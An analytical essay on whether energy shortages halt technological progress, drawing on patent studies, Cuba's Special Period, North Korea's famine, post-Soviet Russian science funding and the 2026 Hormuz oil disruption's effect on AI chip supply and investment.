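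Some researchers argue that energy matters more than its cost share in the long run too. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr replaced raw energy in the growth equation with "useful work", which is essentially the useful energy of the EROI studies. They could then reproduce American growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s with almost none of the unexplained remainder, TFP, that economists normally credit to better technology. Resilience's *Is the slowdown in productivity growth a result of energy costs?* makes the related argument that nobody measures technological knowledge directly and economists assume it explains the growth they can't account for.

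The complaint about TFP is fair, but Ayres and Warr's result doesn't show that energy drives growth. Useful work is energy multiplied by the efficiency of the machines that use it, so their measure counts some technical progress as energy. Energy use and output also rose together for most of the century, and richer people buy more energy, so either could have caused the other.

David Stern's position is more moderate and easier to defend. He and Astrid Kander studied about 150 years of Swedish history and found that growth in energy supply mattered a great deal while energy was scarce, and much less after it became abundant. If that is right, energy's small share of costs today reflects its abundance, and energy would become more important again if the supply shrank.

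### What inventors did about expensive energy

In the long run people can replace equipment and invent better versions of it. In 1932 the British economist John Hicks suggested that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tested the idea on American patents from 1970 to 1994.

For a 1999 draft of the study, Popp sorted energy patents into 22 technologies. Half of them supply energy, such as solar power, and half save it, such as reusing waste heat from factories. He measured each technology's share of all successful American patent applications, so that a general rise or fall in patenting would not affect the result. In most of the 22, applications jumped during the crises of the 1970s. They followed the current price of energy more closely than the prices of earlier years, so inventors evidently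 responded fast. Popp estimated that, in the long run, a 1% rise in energy prices increases energy technologies' share of patents by 0.35%. Doubling the price would therefore raise the share by about 27%.

Patenting in most of the fields peaked in the late 1970s, before energy prices peaked in 1981. Popp suspects that returns diminished because inventors made the easier improvements first. He concludes in *Lessons From Patents* (2003) that higher prices should immediately increase energy research, but that the increase may be short-lived. This weakens the case that invention could offset an energy decline lasting decades, though how much depends on how soon science opens up new possibilities.

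Popp measured shares, so his results are little help in judging whether the shocks reduced invention as a whole. By his count, successful patent applications by Americans fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985. Some economists think research was becoming less productive, while others think inventors had become less willing to patent their findings. *Fueling the innovative process*, a study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins of air conditioners and water heaters in Sears catalogues from 1958 to 1993, also found more change in the direction of invention than in its pace. It found little sign that energy prices sped up technical change overall, although manufacturers did offer more of the efficient models they already knew how to make.

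New inventions accounted for only part of the energy saved. In *The effect of new technology on energy consumption* (2001), Popp matched patents to the 13 industries that used them. He estimated that a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise came from innovation, and the other two-thirds from companies using other inputs instead of energy.

Hassler and colleagues inferred from American output, fuel use and prices how fast energy-saving technology had improved across the whole US economy. It improved by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009, speeding up sharply at the first oil shock.

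Technology that saves labour and capital improved more slowly when energy-saving technology improved faster, as one would expect if engineers moved from one problem to the other. The main estimate implies that when energy-saving technology improves about 1.4 percentage points a year faster, other technology improves 0.1 points a year more slowly. Energy-saving technology improved about 2.4 points a year faster after 1973, which would have slowed other technology by a little under 0.2 points a year. The least favourable estimate implies a slowdown of about 0.4 points. Since growth in output per hour fell by about 1 point, moving researchers to energy probably explains less than half of the fall.

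They also projected what would happen if fossil fuels became steadily scarcer and nobody found new sources of energy. Fuel use per person eventually falls by 1.5% a year, but energy-saving technology improves by about 3.5% a year, so consumption still grows by about 1.9% a year (0.985 × 1.035 ≈ 1.019). Fossil fuels end up accounting for about 7% of national income, or 14% on the less favourable estimate.

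This directly answers the claim that growth must end when energy supply falls, but it relies on saving energy faster than Americans managed after 1973. By the same multiplication, if oil output fell by 3% a year and nothing replaced it, the world would lose 0.7% of its energy each year, and efficiency gains of 2.54% a year would leave output growing by about 1.8%. If all energy fell by 3% a year, output would shrink by about 0.5% a year with the same efficiency gains.

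Even 2.54% probably overstates how fast the technology improved. When ε is nearly zero, the calculation amounts to dividing output by fossil fuel use, so importing steel instead of making it, or generating electricity from uranium instead of oil, would count as progress. Hassler and colleagues repeated the calculation for manufacturing alone and found a similar but less sharp turn in the 1970s, so the growth of services can't explain the whole change.

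### Microprocessors and personal computers in the same decade

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and its 8086 of 1978 had about 29,000. The number had doubled about every two years, through the first oil shock and what was then the worst recession since the 1930s. The Altair, a computer kit for hobbyists, went on sale in 1975, and Apple began selling the Apple II in 1977. IBM launched its personal computer in August 1981, a month into another recession and with oil close to its record price.

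Expensive oil and a weak economy need not stop a young technology. Unlike most products, though, chips used little energy, cost almost nothing to ship and became cheaper every year. The United States also avoided anything like the bank failures of the 1930s, which had ruined the people who backed independent inventors. Expensive fuel also created some customers for chips. General Motors put a small computer in nearly all the 1981 cars it sold in the United States, to control the engine and meet government limits on fuel use and exhaust.

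But computing was too small to make up for slow progress elsewhere. Cato Institute's *Understanding growth slowdown* reports that industries producing information technology made up only 2.5% of American output over the post-war period, yet accounted for most TFP growth after the slowdown began. Even if TFP in a sector of that size grew at the extraordinary rate of 20% a year, it would add only half a percentage point to national growth. Since such a small sector accounted for most TFP growth, the rest of the economy was improving very little.

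Computing is also an example chosen with hindsight. Air transport was among the industries that contributed to the slowdown Nordhaus documented, and someone who judged the decade by its airliners would think that expensive oil had seriously harmed technology.

The chipmakers of the 1970s also never had to manage without power. The United States was short of oil, but coal and nuclear plants kept its electricity output growing, and it generated over a fifth more in 1980 than in 1973.

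## Cuba, North Korea and Russian science after the Soviet collapse

Unlike American chipmakers in the 1970s, many Cubans and North Koreans in the 1990s did not always have electricity. Both countries depended on cheap Soviet oil, which they paid for largely in goods such as sugar. Around 1991 Moscow began to ask for world prices in hard currency, which neither government had much of. Russia kept its oil, but the new state had so little revenue that it stopped paying for most of its research. These losses came within a few years and had no quick remedy, so they resemble a forced energy descent more closely than a recession does.

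### Cuba's Special Period

Oil deliveries to Cuba from the Soviet Union, and then Russia, fell from 13.3 million tonnes in 1989 to 1.8 million in 1992, a drop of 86%. Cubans' own consumption fell by less, because in the 1980s the government had resold some of the Soviet oil abroad. Imports of all kinds shrank by 75% between 1989 and 1993. GDP fell by 35% according to official figures, and many outsiders think it fell by more. In August 1990 Fidel Castro put the country on a war footing, which he called a "Special Period in Peacetime".

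Ecosur's *When the Flow of Oil Stopped* reports that public transport in Cuba almost disappeared, but that bicycles allowed many factories to keep their workers. The government bought more than a million bicycles from China, according to *Cuba past and future* by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster. Farmers went back to ploughing with oxen.

Food was the worst problem. Cuba had imported about half the food its people needed, and its own farms ran on imported fertiliser and diesel. A report quoted in SourceWatch's *Special Period in Time of Peace* puts farm output in 1994 at 54% below its 1989 level. *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans* summarises surveys of Havana and Cienfuegos in which the average diet fell from 2,899 kilocalories a day in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993. Vitamin deficiencies contributed to an epidemic of optic neuropathy, a disease of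 the optic nerve, which damaged the sight of some 50,000 people.

There was no mass starvation, however. The state kept up rationing, schools and free health care, and infant mortality was lower in 1996 than in 1990. This counts against reading the "Pyramid of Energetic Needs" as a list of what a society loses first. The economy began to improve around 1995, but *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances* dates full recovery to after 2000.

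Cuba lived decently on much less oil for a while, though its people ate a third fewer calories and the country still imports most of its food. Peak-oil writers often cite it as proof that a society can manage with much less oil.

### The laboratories Castro kept open

Castro chose three sectors for investment: tourism, food, and biotechnology with medical exports. Perez Villanueva and Albizu-Campos Espiñeira (2023), in *The Development of Cuba's Biotechnology*, report that the state kept investing in the biotechnology industry between 1990 and 1996, at the expense of other parts of the economy. The investment totalled around a billion dollars, according to OnCuba News' *Cuban biotechnology more than a boom*, and created a cluster of research centres west of Havana.

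That figure is hard to interpret because the official exchange rate was one peso to the dollar, while on the street a dollar cost more than 100 pesos in 1994. If the billion includes salaries and building work paid for in pesos, the real cost was much lower.

The programme opened a centre for immunology in 1994, whose researchers spent the next two decades developing a lung-cancer vaccine that American doctors were preparing to test in 2016 (*Can Cuban Science Go Global?*, Scientific American). Biotechnology exports rose from just over $50 million in 2006 to more than $300 million in 2008, so the government waited over ten years for a large return.

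Not everyone agrees that the field thrived. *Vaccine market and production capabilities in the Americas* puts its high point in the 1980s and describes a slowdown in production and patents after the Soviet collapse. Both accounts could be right, because steady funding does not guarantee a supply of enzymes and spare parts. In any case, the government was protecting an industry that already existed. Cuban scientists had learned to make interferon, an antiviral and cancer drug, in 1981, after six of them spent a week in a Helsinki laboratory. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, estimates that the main genetic engineering centre, which opened in 1986, cost $150 million or more to build and equip.

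Other sciences did much worse. The government abandoned a half-built nuclear power station at Juraguá, experimental physicists could not get parts for their Soviet instruments, and libraries could no longer afford foreign journals. Baracca and Franconi (2016), who give these examples in *Cuba*, describe the damage as serious even though they strongly sympathise with Cuban policy. In *In from the Cold* (Stone, 2015), the physicist Ernesto Altshuler says he survived as a "guerrilla scientist" by looking for new phenomena in everyday objects. For example, he used ants to study how crowds panic.

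Cuba lost one field, semiconductor devices, before the crisis. In the mid-1970s its physicists were making them about as well as anyone in Latin America. Then manufacturers in rich countries began to pack far more components onto each chip, and Baracca and Franconi say this shut developing countries out of the field altogether. Cuba still had all its Soviet oil at the time, but its market was too small to pay for a modern chip factory.

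### Famine and missiles in North Korea

According to South Korean government statistics, North Korea's crude oil imports fell from about 18.5 million barrels in 1990 to under 4 million in 1998. Electricity output fell by almost 40%. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimates that the North's economy shrank every year from 1990 to 1998, by about 30% in all.

North Korea coped no better than Cuba without oil, even though it got most of its energy from coal and hydropower. Its power stations needed coal, its mines needed electricity for pumps and lifts, and electric trains carried the coal from the mines to the power stations. A failure at any point reduced supply at the other two. Floods in 1995 and 1996 then submerged many of the mines. Energy from one source could not easily replace energy from another, and in that situation energy's small share of costs badly understates the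 damage from losing it.

North Korea has little good farmland, and its harvests depended on electric irrigation pumps and large amounts of fertiliser, which factories made from coal and oil products. By the late 1990s those factories were making only a small fraction of what farmers had once used. State rations, on which most city people lived, largely stopped. Early estimates of famine deaths ran as high as 3 million. The demographers Daniel Goodkind and Lorraine West later estimated 600,000 to 1 million, and Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek estimated 240,000 to 420,000.

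The loss of energy explains North Korea's bad harvests better than it explains the deaths. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland argue in *Famine in North Korea* (2007) that the government cut its commercial food imports when foreign aid arrived, in effect spending the savings elsewhere. Cuba's government, by contrast, made rationing work and in 1994 let farmers sell part of their harvest in open markets.

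North Korea kept developing weapons throughout. It tested the medium-range Nodong missile in 1993 and fired a longer-range rocket over Japan in August 1998, towards the end of the famine. It did stop making plutonium in 1994, under an agreement with the United States that brought it 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, roughly as much as all the crude it imported in 1998. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

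These were old technologies. The Nodong was an enlarged Scud, a Soviet missile from the 1950s, and the plutonium came from a reactor that resembled a British design of the same decade. North Korea also sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan, among others, and had Pakistani help with enriching uranium. The programme shows that a starving country can reproduce what others did forty years earlier, but not that it could have invented any of it.

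### Russian research without a paymaster

Russia's case is different because it was never short of fuel. Its oil output did fall by almost half between 1987 and 1996, mainly because producers had no money for drilling and maintenance. The decline of nearly 7% a year was not far below the 8% that the IEA expects for the world if investment stops. But Russians needed less oil as their factories closed, and the country still had plenty to export.

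Scientists lost their funding instead. At the end of the 1980s about 97% of it came from the state budget. Dezhina and Graham (2002), in *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*, give these figures:

| | 1991 | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal spending on civilian science, % of GNP | 1.03 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Research staff, % of 1990 level | 86 | 79 | 55 | 44 | 45 |

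GNP was shrinking too, so federal spending on civilian science fell about fivefold in real terms. Institutes practically stopped buying equipment so they could keep paying salaries, but research was still among the worst-paid work in the country. Directors rented out rooms. They also kept "ghost members" on their staff lists who drew salaries from other jobs, so the true loss of staff was greater than the table shows.

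Estimates of how many Russian researchers emigrated between 1993 and 1996 range from 7,000 to 40,000. By one estimate, for each researcher who went abroad, ten others left science for other work inside Russia. The first to emigrate, around 1990, were mostly scientists with international reputations, but many graduate students and young researchers left between 1994 and 1998. The share of Russia's researchers who were in their thirties fell from 24% in 1994 to 18% in 1998, which threatened the supply of people who could train the next generation.

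Russian scientists' pay eventually recovered. A scientist who began as a student intern in 2005 recalls in The Moscow Times (2023) that people then saw research as an exotic hobby, but oil money had made it a well-paid career a decade later. The damage to Russian science lasted at least fifteen years, several times longer than a typical recession.

### What $500 did

In December 1992 the financier George Soros pledged $100 million to keep former Soviet scientists at work. His foundation began by giving more than 26,000 of them emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary, at a total cost of about $13 million. To hand out the money quickly, it gave a grant to any applicant with a low income who had published three papers in recognised journals since 1988.

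Ganguli (2011) used this rule as a natural experiment in *Saving Soviet Science*. A physicist whose last three papers came out in 1988, 1992 and 1992 qualified for a grant, while a colleague whose papers came out in 1987, 1992 and 1992 did not, although the two were probably equally able. If scientists who narrowly qualified did better after 1993 than those who narrowly missed out, the grant money is the likely cause.

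Many who qualified never applied. About 26% of those just above the line received a grant, compared with 11% of those just below, some of whom appear as grantees only because of errors in matching names. Scientists just above the line went on to publish an average of 1.97 papers in 1994–97, and those just below published 1.65. If the grants caused the whole gap of 0.32 papers, and only 15 more people in every hundred got one, each grant was worth 0.32 / 0.15, or about 2.1 papers. Ganguli's full model uses more years of data and allows for the length of each career:

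| | Scientists just below the line | Estimated effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–97 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 percentage points |

This works out at about $100 per extra paper. In the published version, Ganguli (2017) again found that grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Dividing by 0.15 multiplies any other difference between the two groups by nearly seven, and the 41-point estimate has a standard error of 17 points. The estimate that grants cut emigration from Moscow by 32 points among those who stayed in science is hard to take literally, because only about 10% of all such scientists near the line emigrated. In a simpler comparison that ignores who took the money, those who qualified published about 20% more papers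 a year, but this result was only weakly significant.

The grants were most effective at keeping people in science outside Moscow, where other jobs and funders were scarce. A second grant of $1,000, for the research teams of about 2,000 leading scientists, raised the leaders' output by about 8% but also made them more likely to emigrate. The increase in emigration makes sense if publishing steadily was the best way to get a job abroad.

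Even allowing for a large error, the study shows how cheaply a government can keep scientists working after a crash. Russia had trained far more scientists than it could still pay, and small grants were enough to stop many from leaving. However, such grants do not fix broken laboratory equipment.

### What a shrinking state can protect

Protecting one field takes little money. Suppose a country's output falls from 100 units to 67, and the government keeps spending 0.3 units on a favoured field instead of cutting it by a third like everything else. The rest of the country then has 66.7 units instead of 66.8, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

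Protecting everything that the industry depends on is much harder. A vaccine laboratory needs steady electricity, pure chemicals, mechanics who can repair a centrifuge and schools that train biologists. A government can give one campus its own generators and first claim on foreign currency, but it can't do this for a whole economy. Technical skill therefore declines outside the protected field, which relies on stockpiles, imports and people who trained before the crisis. Cuba shows the later stage of this decline. A chemist at the University of Havana told Scientific American that about 22 of the chemistry department's 70 or so lecturers with doctorates left for jobs abroad in 2015 alone.

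About three-quarters of Soviet research was military, and after the collapse it fell further than civilian research, although in 1990 it would probably have seemed the likelier of the two to survive. It fell further because Russia's new leaders wanted to demilitarise and feared strikes by miners more than protests by physicists. Cuba and North Korea, by contrast, kept their old rulers and priorities. So whether a field survives a crash seems to depend at least as much on who is in power as on how much energy is left.

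### Help from abroad

All three countries declined while the rest of the world was doing well, and all three got help from abroad. China sold Cuba bicycles, and Cuban physicists found new partners in Spain, Mexico and Brazil. Cheap Venezuelan oil later replaced some of the Soviet supply. AS/COA's *Seven Charts on Cuba's Economic Woes* describes Cuba's present crisis as the deepest since the 1990s, partly because Cuba has lost Venezuelan support. North Korea received food aid and fuel from its enemies. One Russian official estimated that foreigners were paying for about half of Russian basic science in 1995.

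Customers abroad mattered as much as donors. Cuban vaccines and North Korean missiles both earned hard currency, which gave the governments a reason beyond national pride to protect these programmes. Soros's $500 grants were worth so much because the average Russian wage was about $26 a month and dollars could still buy goods from working economies. In a global decline, no foreign currency would have that buying power. Nobody would be making new instruments like those Russian scientists bought once oil money returned. A state that gave AI the priority Castro gave vaccines would need advanced chips as well as money for salaries.

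Emigration also preserved Soviet scientists' expertise. Borjas and Doran report in *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* that the Soviet collapse brought the United States its largest sudden influx of scientists and ideas since the Second World War. The newcomers' knowledge survived even though the paper found little sign that they made the scientists already there more productive. If every country were in decline, unemployed scientists would have no better place to move to.

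A global energy descent might be easier to bear in two respects. It would probably be slower, which would give governments time to decide what to save and to train people for it. Cuba lost at least 35% of its output in four years, whereas the world would lose about 15% of its energy in 23 years if oil output fell by 3% a year and nothing replaced it. Fewer scientists would also be tempted to move abroad. However, most of those who left Russian science stayed in Russia and went into business or other work that paid, and physicists in a poorer world would have the same reason to leave science.

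## The oil disruption of 2026 and the AI boom that continued through it

The losses after the Soviet collapse fell on a few countries while the rest of the world prospered, but the war in the Persian Gulf in 2026 raised the price of oil for every importer at once. Technology companies were spending record sums on AI at the time, so the war tested whether that spending, and the chip factories it depended on, could survive an energy shock.

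### The strait from February to December

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed. The strait is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and about 20 million barrels of oil a day, nearly a fifth of what the world uses, had been passing through it. According to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026), the flow averaged 2.7 million barrels a day in March, April and May. Exports from Iraq and Kuwait fell by more than 80% between February and March. Saudi Arabia's fell by only 38%, because it could pump some of its crude to the Red Sea.

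Brent futures, the main international benchmark, stood at about $73 a barrel before the war and touched $119 in mid-March. Buyers who needed a cargo of North Sea crude straight away paid as much as $144 in early April, a record.

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June that set out a 60-day ceasefire and a plan to reopen the strait. The Maritime Executive's *The Continuously Shifting Control of the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes what followed. The agreement collapsed in July, and on 14 July President Trump reinstated a naval blockade of Iran. At the end of July the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, announced a blockade of Saudi Arabia. In August an attack on the Saudi pipeline to the Red Sea briefly stopped exports by that route too. The strait carried 7.6 mb/d in August.

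Crude exports then recovered faster than diplomacy progressed. Tankers crossed at night under American protection, staying close to the coast of Oman with their tracking systems off, and transferred their oil to other ships waiting outside. By October the Gulf was exporting 82% as much crude as before the war, but still only about half as much refined products and liquefied petroleum gas. Iran responded by attacking more ships. Daily Sabah's *Hormuz workarounds keep Mideast oil flowing, but risks mount* reports that attackers hit at least 33 vessels in November and that 26 seafarers had died since the war began.

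In early December American and Iranian forces were fighting over the strait more intensely than at any time since the summer, according to a New York Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Oil rises for third day on report of intensified Hormuz clashes* (2026). Brent was near $95, about 30% above its pre-war price. An analyst at Raymond James estimated that the world was still losing roughly 5 million barrels of oil a day.

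News' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026) reports from the IEA's annual outlook that the total loss of Gulf oil passed 1.3 billion barrels in June and had reached 2.8 billion by November. The later total equals about 27 days of world consumption. The loss averaged more than 10 mb/d, or about a tenth of what the world uses. Fatih Birol, the IEA's director, wrote that the crisis "dwarfs the scale of the oil shocks of the 1970s". As a share of world supply, the average loss was larger than the 7.5% that Hamilton gives for 1973 but close to his 10.1% for the Suez crisis. This shortage was still going on after nine months, though, while the Suez shortage ended within months.

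### What made up for the missing oil

The IEA estimated in November that world oil demand would fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026, or about 2.6%, to 102.3 mb/d, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency. In February, just before the war, the IEA had expected demand to grow by 0.85 mb/d. People and businesses therefore used about 3.4% less oil than they otherwise would have, although a tenth of supply was lost.

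The gap was widest in the spring, when the strait was carrying about 17 mb/d less than usual but second-quarter demand was only 5 mb/d lower than a year earlier. Part of the difference was surplus oil that would otherwise have gone into storage. For a year, the world had produced more oil than it used, and the IEA had forecast a surplus of 3.7 mb/d for 2026.

Stocks provided another 3.8 mb/d on average in the first months. Saudi Arabia raised its exports from the Red Sea port of Yanbu from 2 to more than 5 mb/d. The United Arab Emirates has a pipeline to Fujairah, a port outside the strait, and by early June its exports were back to almost 85% of normal. Producers outside the Gulf were slower to increase exports. *Global Oil Flows Plunge as Hormuz Disruption Chokes Tanker Trade* (Schuler, 2026) reported in April that their exports had risen by only 1.4 mb/d. By May the United States was exporting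 a record 13.1 mb/d of crude and refined products, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier, though some of this came from American storage.

China helped by cutting its crude imports by 4.6 mb/d, or 40%, between February and May. It had imported and stored huge amounts of oil in the months before the war, and it made up for the lower imports partly by drawing on its stockpile and partly by consuming less. The cut therefore overlaps with the other figures and can't simply be added to them. But it helped other Asian buyers a great deal, because they would otherwise have had to bid against China for the same cargoes.

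Within two weeks of the first attacks, the IEA's member governments agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks, their largest release ever. About 330 million had reached the market by November, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Erstmals wird weltweit mehr gekühlt als geheizt* (2026). The American strategic reserve fell to its lowest level since at least 1982.

Estimates of the total fall in stocks differ by a factor of two. The IEA puts it at 462 million barrels by the end of October, according to Libnanews' *Oil* (2026). JPMorgan estimated 555 million by mid-September, a third of what the bank had once modelled. Stocks rose by 52 million barrels in October, so these two estimates are close. Sultan Al Jaber, the head of Abu Dhabi's national oil company, said in November that nearly a billion barrels had gone. He was calling for more storage at the time, and his figure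 is hard to reconcile with the others.

The oil market returned to surplus in the last quarter of the year. Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (2026) reports that the IEA expected supply to exceed consumption by 1.7 million barrels a day. But stocks on land were at their lowest since at least 2016, because much of the recovered oil was still at sea. Diesel was much scarcer than crude. In mid-November it cost 77% more in Europe than before the war, partly because attacks on Russian energy infrastructure had also reduced Russian supplies.

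The cuts in consumption fell heavily on plastics. The IEA expects oil demand to rise by 2 mb/d in 2027, and nearly 80% of that rebound is in the raw materials for petrochemicals, the products the war affected most. It expects demand for road fuels to recover much less, because high prices have led drivers to buy electric and more efficient vehicles. Birol told Evans that the crisis was "turbocharging" electrification. Economists who expect substitution would predict this shift, although one year is too short to tell how much of it will last.

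### Helium, gas and chemicals for chip factories

The more alarming warnings about AI in March concerned materials other than oil. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium before the war. Plants extract helium from natural gas as they cool the gas to a liquid for shipping, so when they stop making liquefied natural gas (LNG), they stop making helium too. Qatar's state energy company halted LNG production in early March after drones attacked its main site at Ras Laffan. Later strikes caused damage that takes years to repair.

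Chipmakers blow helium across the back of a silicon wafer to keep it at an even temperature while they etch circuits into the front. Helium conducts heat well and reacts with nothing, and for some steps they have no good substitute. It is also hard to stockpile, because the containers that carry liquid helium keep it cold for roughly six weeks, after which it warms up and escapes.

South Korea, which makes most of the memory chips that AI systems use, bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Kim Young-bae, a South Korean lawmaker who had met executives from Samsung and other companies, warned in early March that chip production could suffer if materials from the Middle East stopped arriving.

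Taiwan had a different weakness, its reliance on imported gas for electricity. TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, depends on the island's power grid. Taiwan generated more than 40% of its electricity from gas and bought about a third of its LNG from Qatar, so Qatari gas supplied around 15% of its power. The law required importers to store only 11 days' supply. South Korea was less exposed because it had large nuclear and coal plants to fall back on.

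The third risk was to the supply of chemicals. Factories clean wafers with sulphuric acid and alcohol, and print circuits using solvents and resins. Refiners recover the sulphur in the acid from oil and gas, and most of the other chemicals are made from petrochemicals, which the Gulf had exported in large quantities.

The chipmakers were calmer than the politicians. SK Hynix, the leading maker of memory for AI chips, said in March that it had enough helium in stock and several suppliers. TSMC told investors in April that it expected no near-term effect on its operations, also citing safety stocks of helium and suppliers in different regions.

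Later results suggest they were right. Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, relies on TSMC to make them and on Korean companies for much of the memory. Fortune (August 2026) reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* that Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July was $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier. Revenue is an imperfect measure of production, because scarcity also raises prices. But sales could hardly have doubled if the factories in Taiwan and South Korea had been idle for lack of gas or helium.

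The chipmakers probably escaped the helium shortage because they could outbid other buyers. Chipmaking uses well under half of the world's helium, so there was enough for chipmakers if other users bought less. Helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, so a chipmaker can pay several times the usual price without much harm to its profits. Some welders can switch to argon, and people can go without party balloons. In the calculations on the 1970s oil shocks, losing an input did the most damage where nothing could replace it. Trade reduces that damage when buyers who can find a substitute give up their share to those who can't.

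The same was true of gas. By November the world had lost 60 billion cubic metres of Gulf gas, about a tenth of a normal year's LNG trade. Asia had been taking nearly 90% of the LNG that passed through the strait. Taiwan could afford replacement cargoes, but poorer importers were much worse off. The IEA warned that high fuel prices and shortages threatened to slow the spread of electricity and clean cooking in developing countries. As a result, millions of people may cook on wood for longer, a harm that chipmakers' accounts don't measure.

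AI's computers were in direct danger only in the Gulf. In early March, drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region went down. The attacks had little effect on AI as a whole, because most of the world's AI computing is in the United States, which exports both oil and gas. They matter more for the future of the Gulf, where governments had been offering cheap energy to attract some of the largest planned AI sites, and developers must now weigh that energy against the risk of drone strikes.

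### Growth and who got it

The clearest evidence that AI spending cushioned the world economy comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In October it predicted that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, compared with 3.5% in 2025. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports that strong AI investment was offsetting the energy shock. This investment was the main reason the IMF had raised its 2026 forecast from the 3.0% it gave in July.

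Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, said growth would have been only 2.5% if countries and companies had not drawn on reserves, found other suppliers and energy sources, and used less oil. So those measures saved about 0.6% of world output. The 2.5% is an estimate of growth without those measures, not without AI. AI's contribution is harder to isolate, but it was probably larger than the small upgrade to the growth forecast since July, because forecasters already expected heavy AI spending by then.

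The averages hide very large losses. The IMF expected these changes in output in 2026:

| | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kuwait | −16.7% |
| Iraq | −16.0% |
| Qatar | −15.6% |
| Iran | −7.6% |
| United Arab Emirates | −3.9% |
| Saudi Arabia | −3.3% |
| Euro zone | 1.1% |
| United States | 2.3% |
| China | 4.5% |
| India | 7.0% |

Kuwait's loss in one year is more than half of America's loss in the four worst years of the Depression. Kuwait had plenty of oil but could not sell it, the reverse of Cuba's problem in the 1990s.

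Elsewhere, countries were divided largely by whether they take part in the AI industry. South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, which all supply AI hardware, got some of the largest upgrades. The IMF downgraded several countries that import energy and make nothing for AI. Thirty-two countries accounted for 95% of the world's growth, down from 54 in the April forecast.

AI investment kept total output growing while other businesses cut back, because it employed people to build data centres and make the equipment for them. It did not replace any of the missing oil. GDP counts a new data centre as output in the year workers build it, whether or not it ever makes money. GDP may therefore be rising in Thailand, where factories make parts for servers, even while some taxi drivers there can't afford fuel.

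The AI boom also carried risks. The IMF expected AI spending to keep upward pressure on prices, with world inflation at 4.7% in 2026. It estimated that if AI failed to raise productivity and investors pulled out, world output would be 1.1% lower by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower. If a worse war pushed oil to $130 a barrel until the end of March 2027, growth would be 0.2 percentage points lower in 2026 and 0.5 points lower in 2027. By these estimates, the world had become more vulnerable to a loss of confidence in AI than to another large rise in the oil price.

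### Spending on AI and what it bought

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, most of it in data centres and the chips that fill them (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). This was 77% more than the $410 billion they had spent in 2025. The total dates from after their first-quarter results, when the strait had been almost shut for two months and oil was close to its highest price, so they evidently did not see the war as a reason to delay investment.

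The $315 billion increase in the four companies' investment is about as large as the extra amount the world was expected to spend on imported fuel because of higher prices. The IEA expected global spending on imported oil and gas to rise by 25% in 2026, or about $320 billion, to $1.6 trillion. The investment pays for new equipment, while the extra fuel spending mostly moves money from importers to exporters. Still, the comparison helps show how investment by four companies could affect global growth figures.

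Like the companies that kept their laboratories going in the 1930s, these companies had large profits and little need for bank loans. They also had no reason to fear for their own fuel supply. An oil shortage could have affected AI only through their customers or shareholders, and both stayed with them in 2026.

AI systems also continued to improve at about the usual pace. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than Epoch's trend of 14 a year since September 2024.

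This is weaker evidence than the spending figures. Companies probably trained the 2026 models mostly on chips ordered before the war, and researchers had worked out many of the methods even earlier. If the disruption had cut chip deliveries in the summer, the effect on the best models might not have appeared until 2027. Nvidia's sales make that delayed effect unlikely but don't rule it out.

### Why a lasting decline would be different

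The 2026 shock was harsher in one respect than the decline peak-oil writers expect, because it came almost overnight. Yet chipmaking, which has one of the longest supply chains of any industry, boomed. This counts against their claim that research and industries with long supply chains would suffer the first cuts. It was mainly the poorest people who went without, and the materials that ran short were mainly those used to make plastics.

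But stocks can cover a shortage only for a time. Suppose that demand would have stayed at 105 mb/d and that supply fell by 3% a year from that level, with nothing to replace it:

| Year of decline | Average shortfall | Barrels lost since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 mb/d | 1.1 billion |
| 2 | 6.2 mb/d | 3.4 billion |
| 3 | 9.2 mb/d | 6.8 billion |
| 4 | 12.0 mb/d | 11.2 billion |

The war removed 2.8 billion barrels of oil in under nine months. A decline of 3% a year would take most of two years to remove that much, but by the fourth year the shortfall would be larger than the average loss in 2026 and still growing. The world had about 8.2 billion barrels in storage before the war. Those stocks would run out during the fourth year even if owners could sell every barrel, and they can't, because pipelines and refineries need some oil in them to work. China could cut its imports by 40%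 in 2026 partly because it had filled its tanks beforehand, and no country could repeat that year after year.

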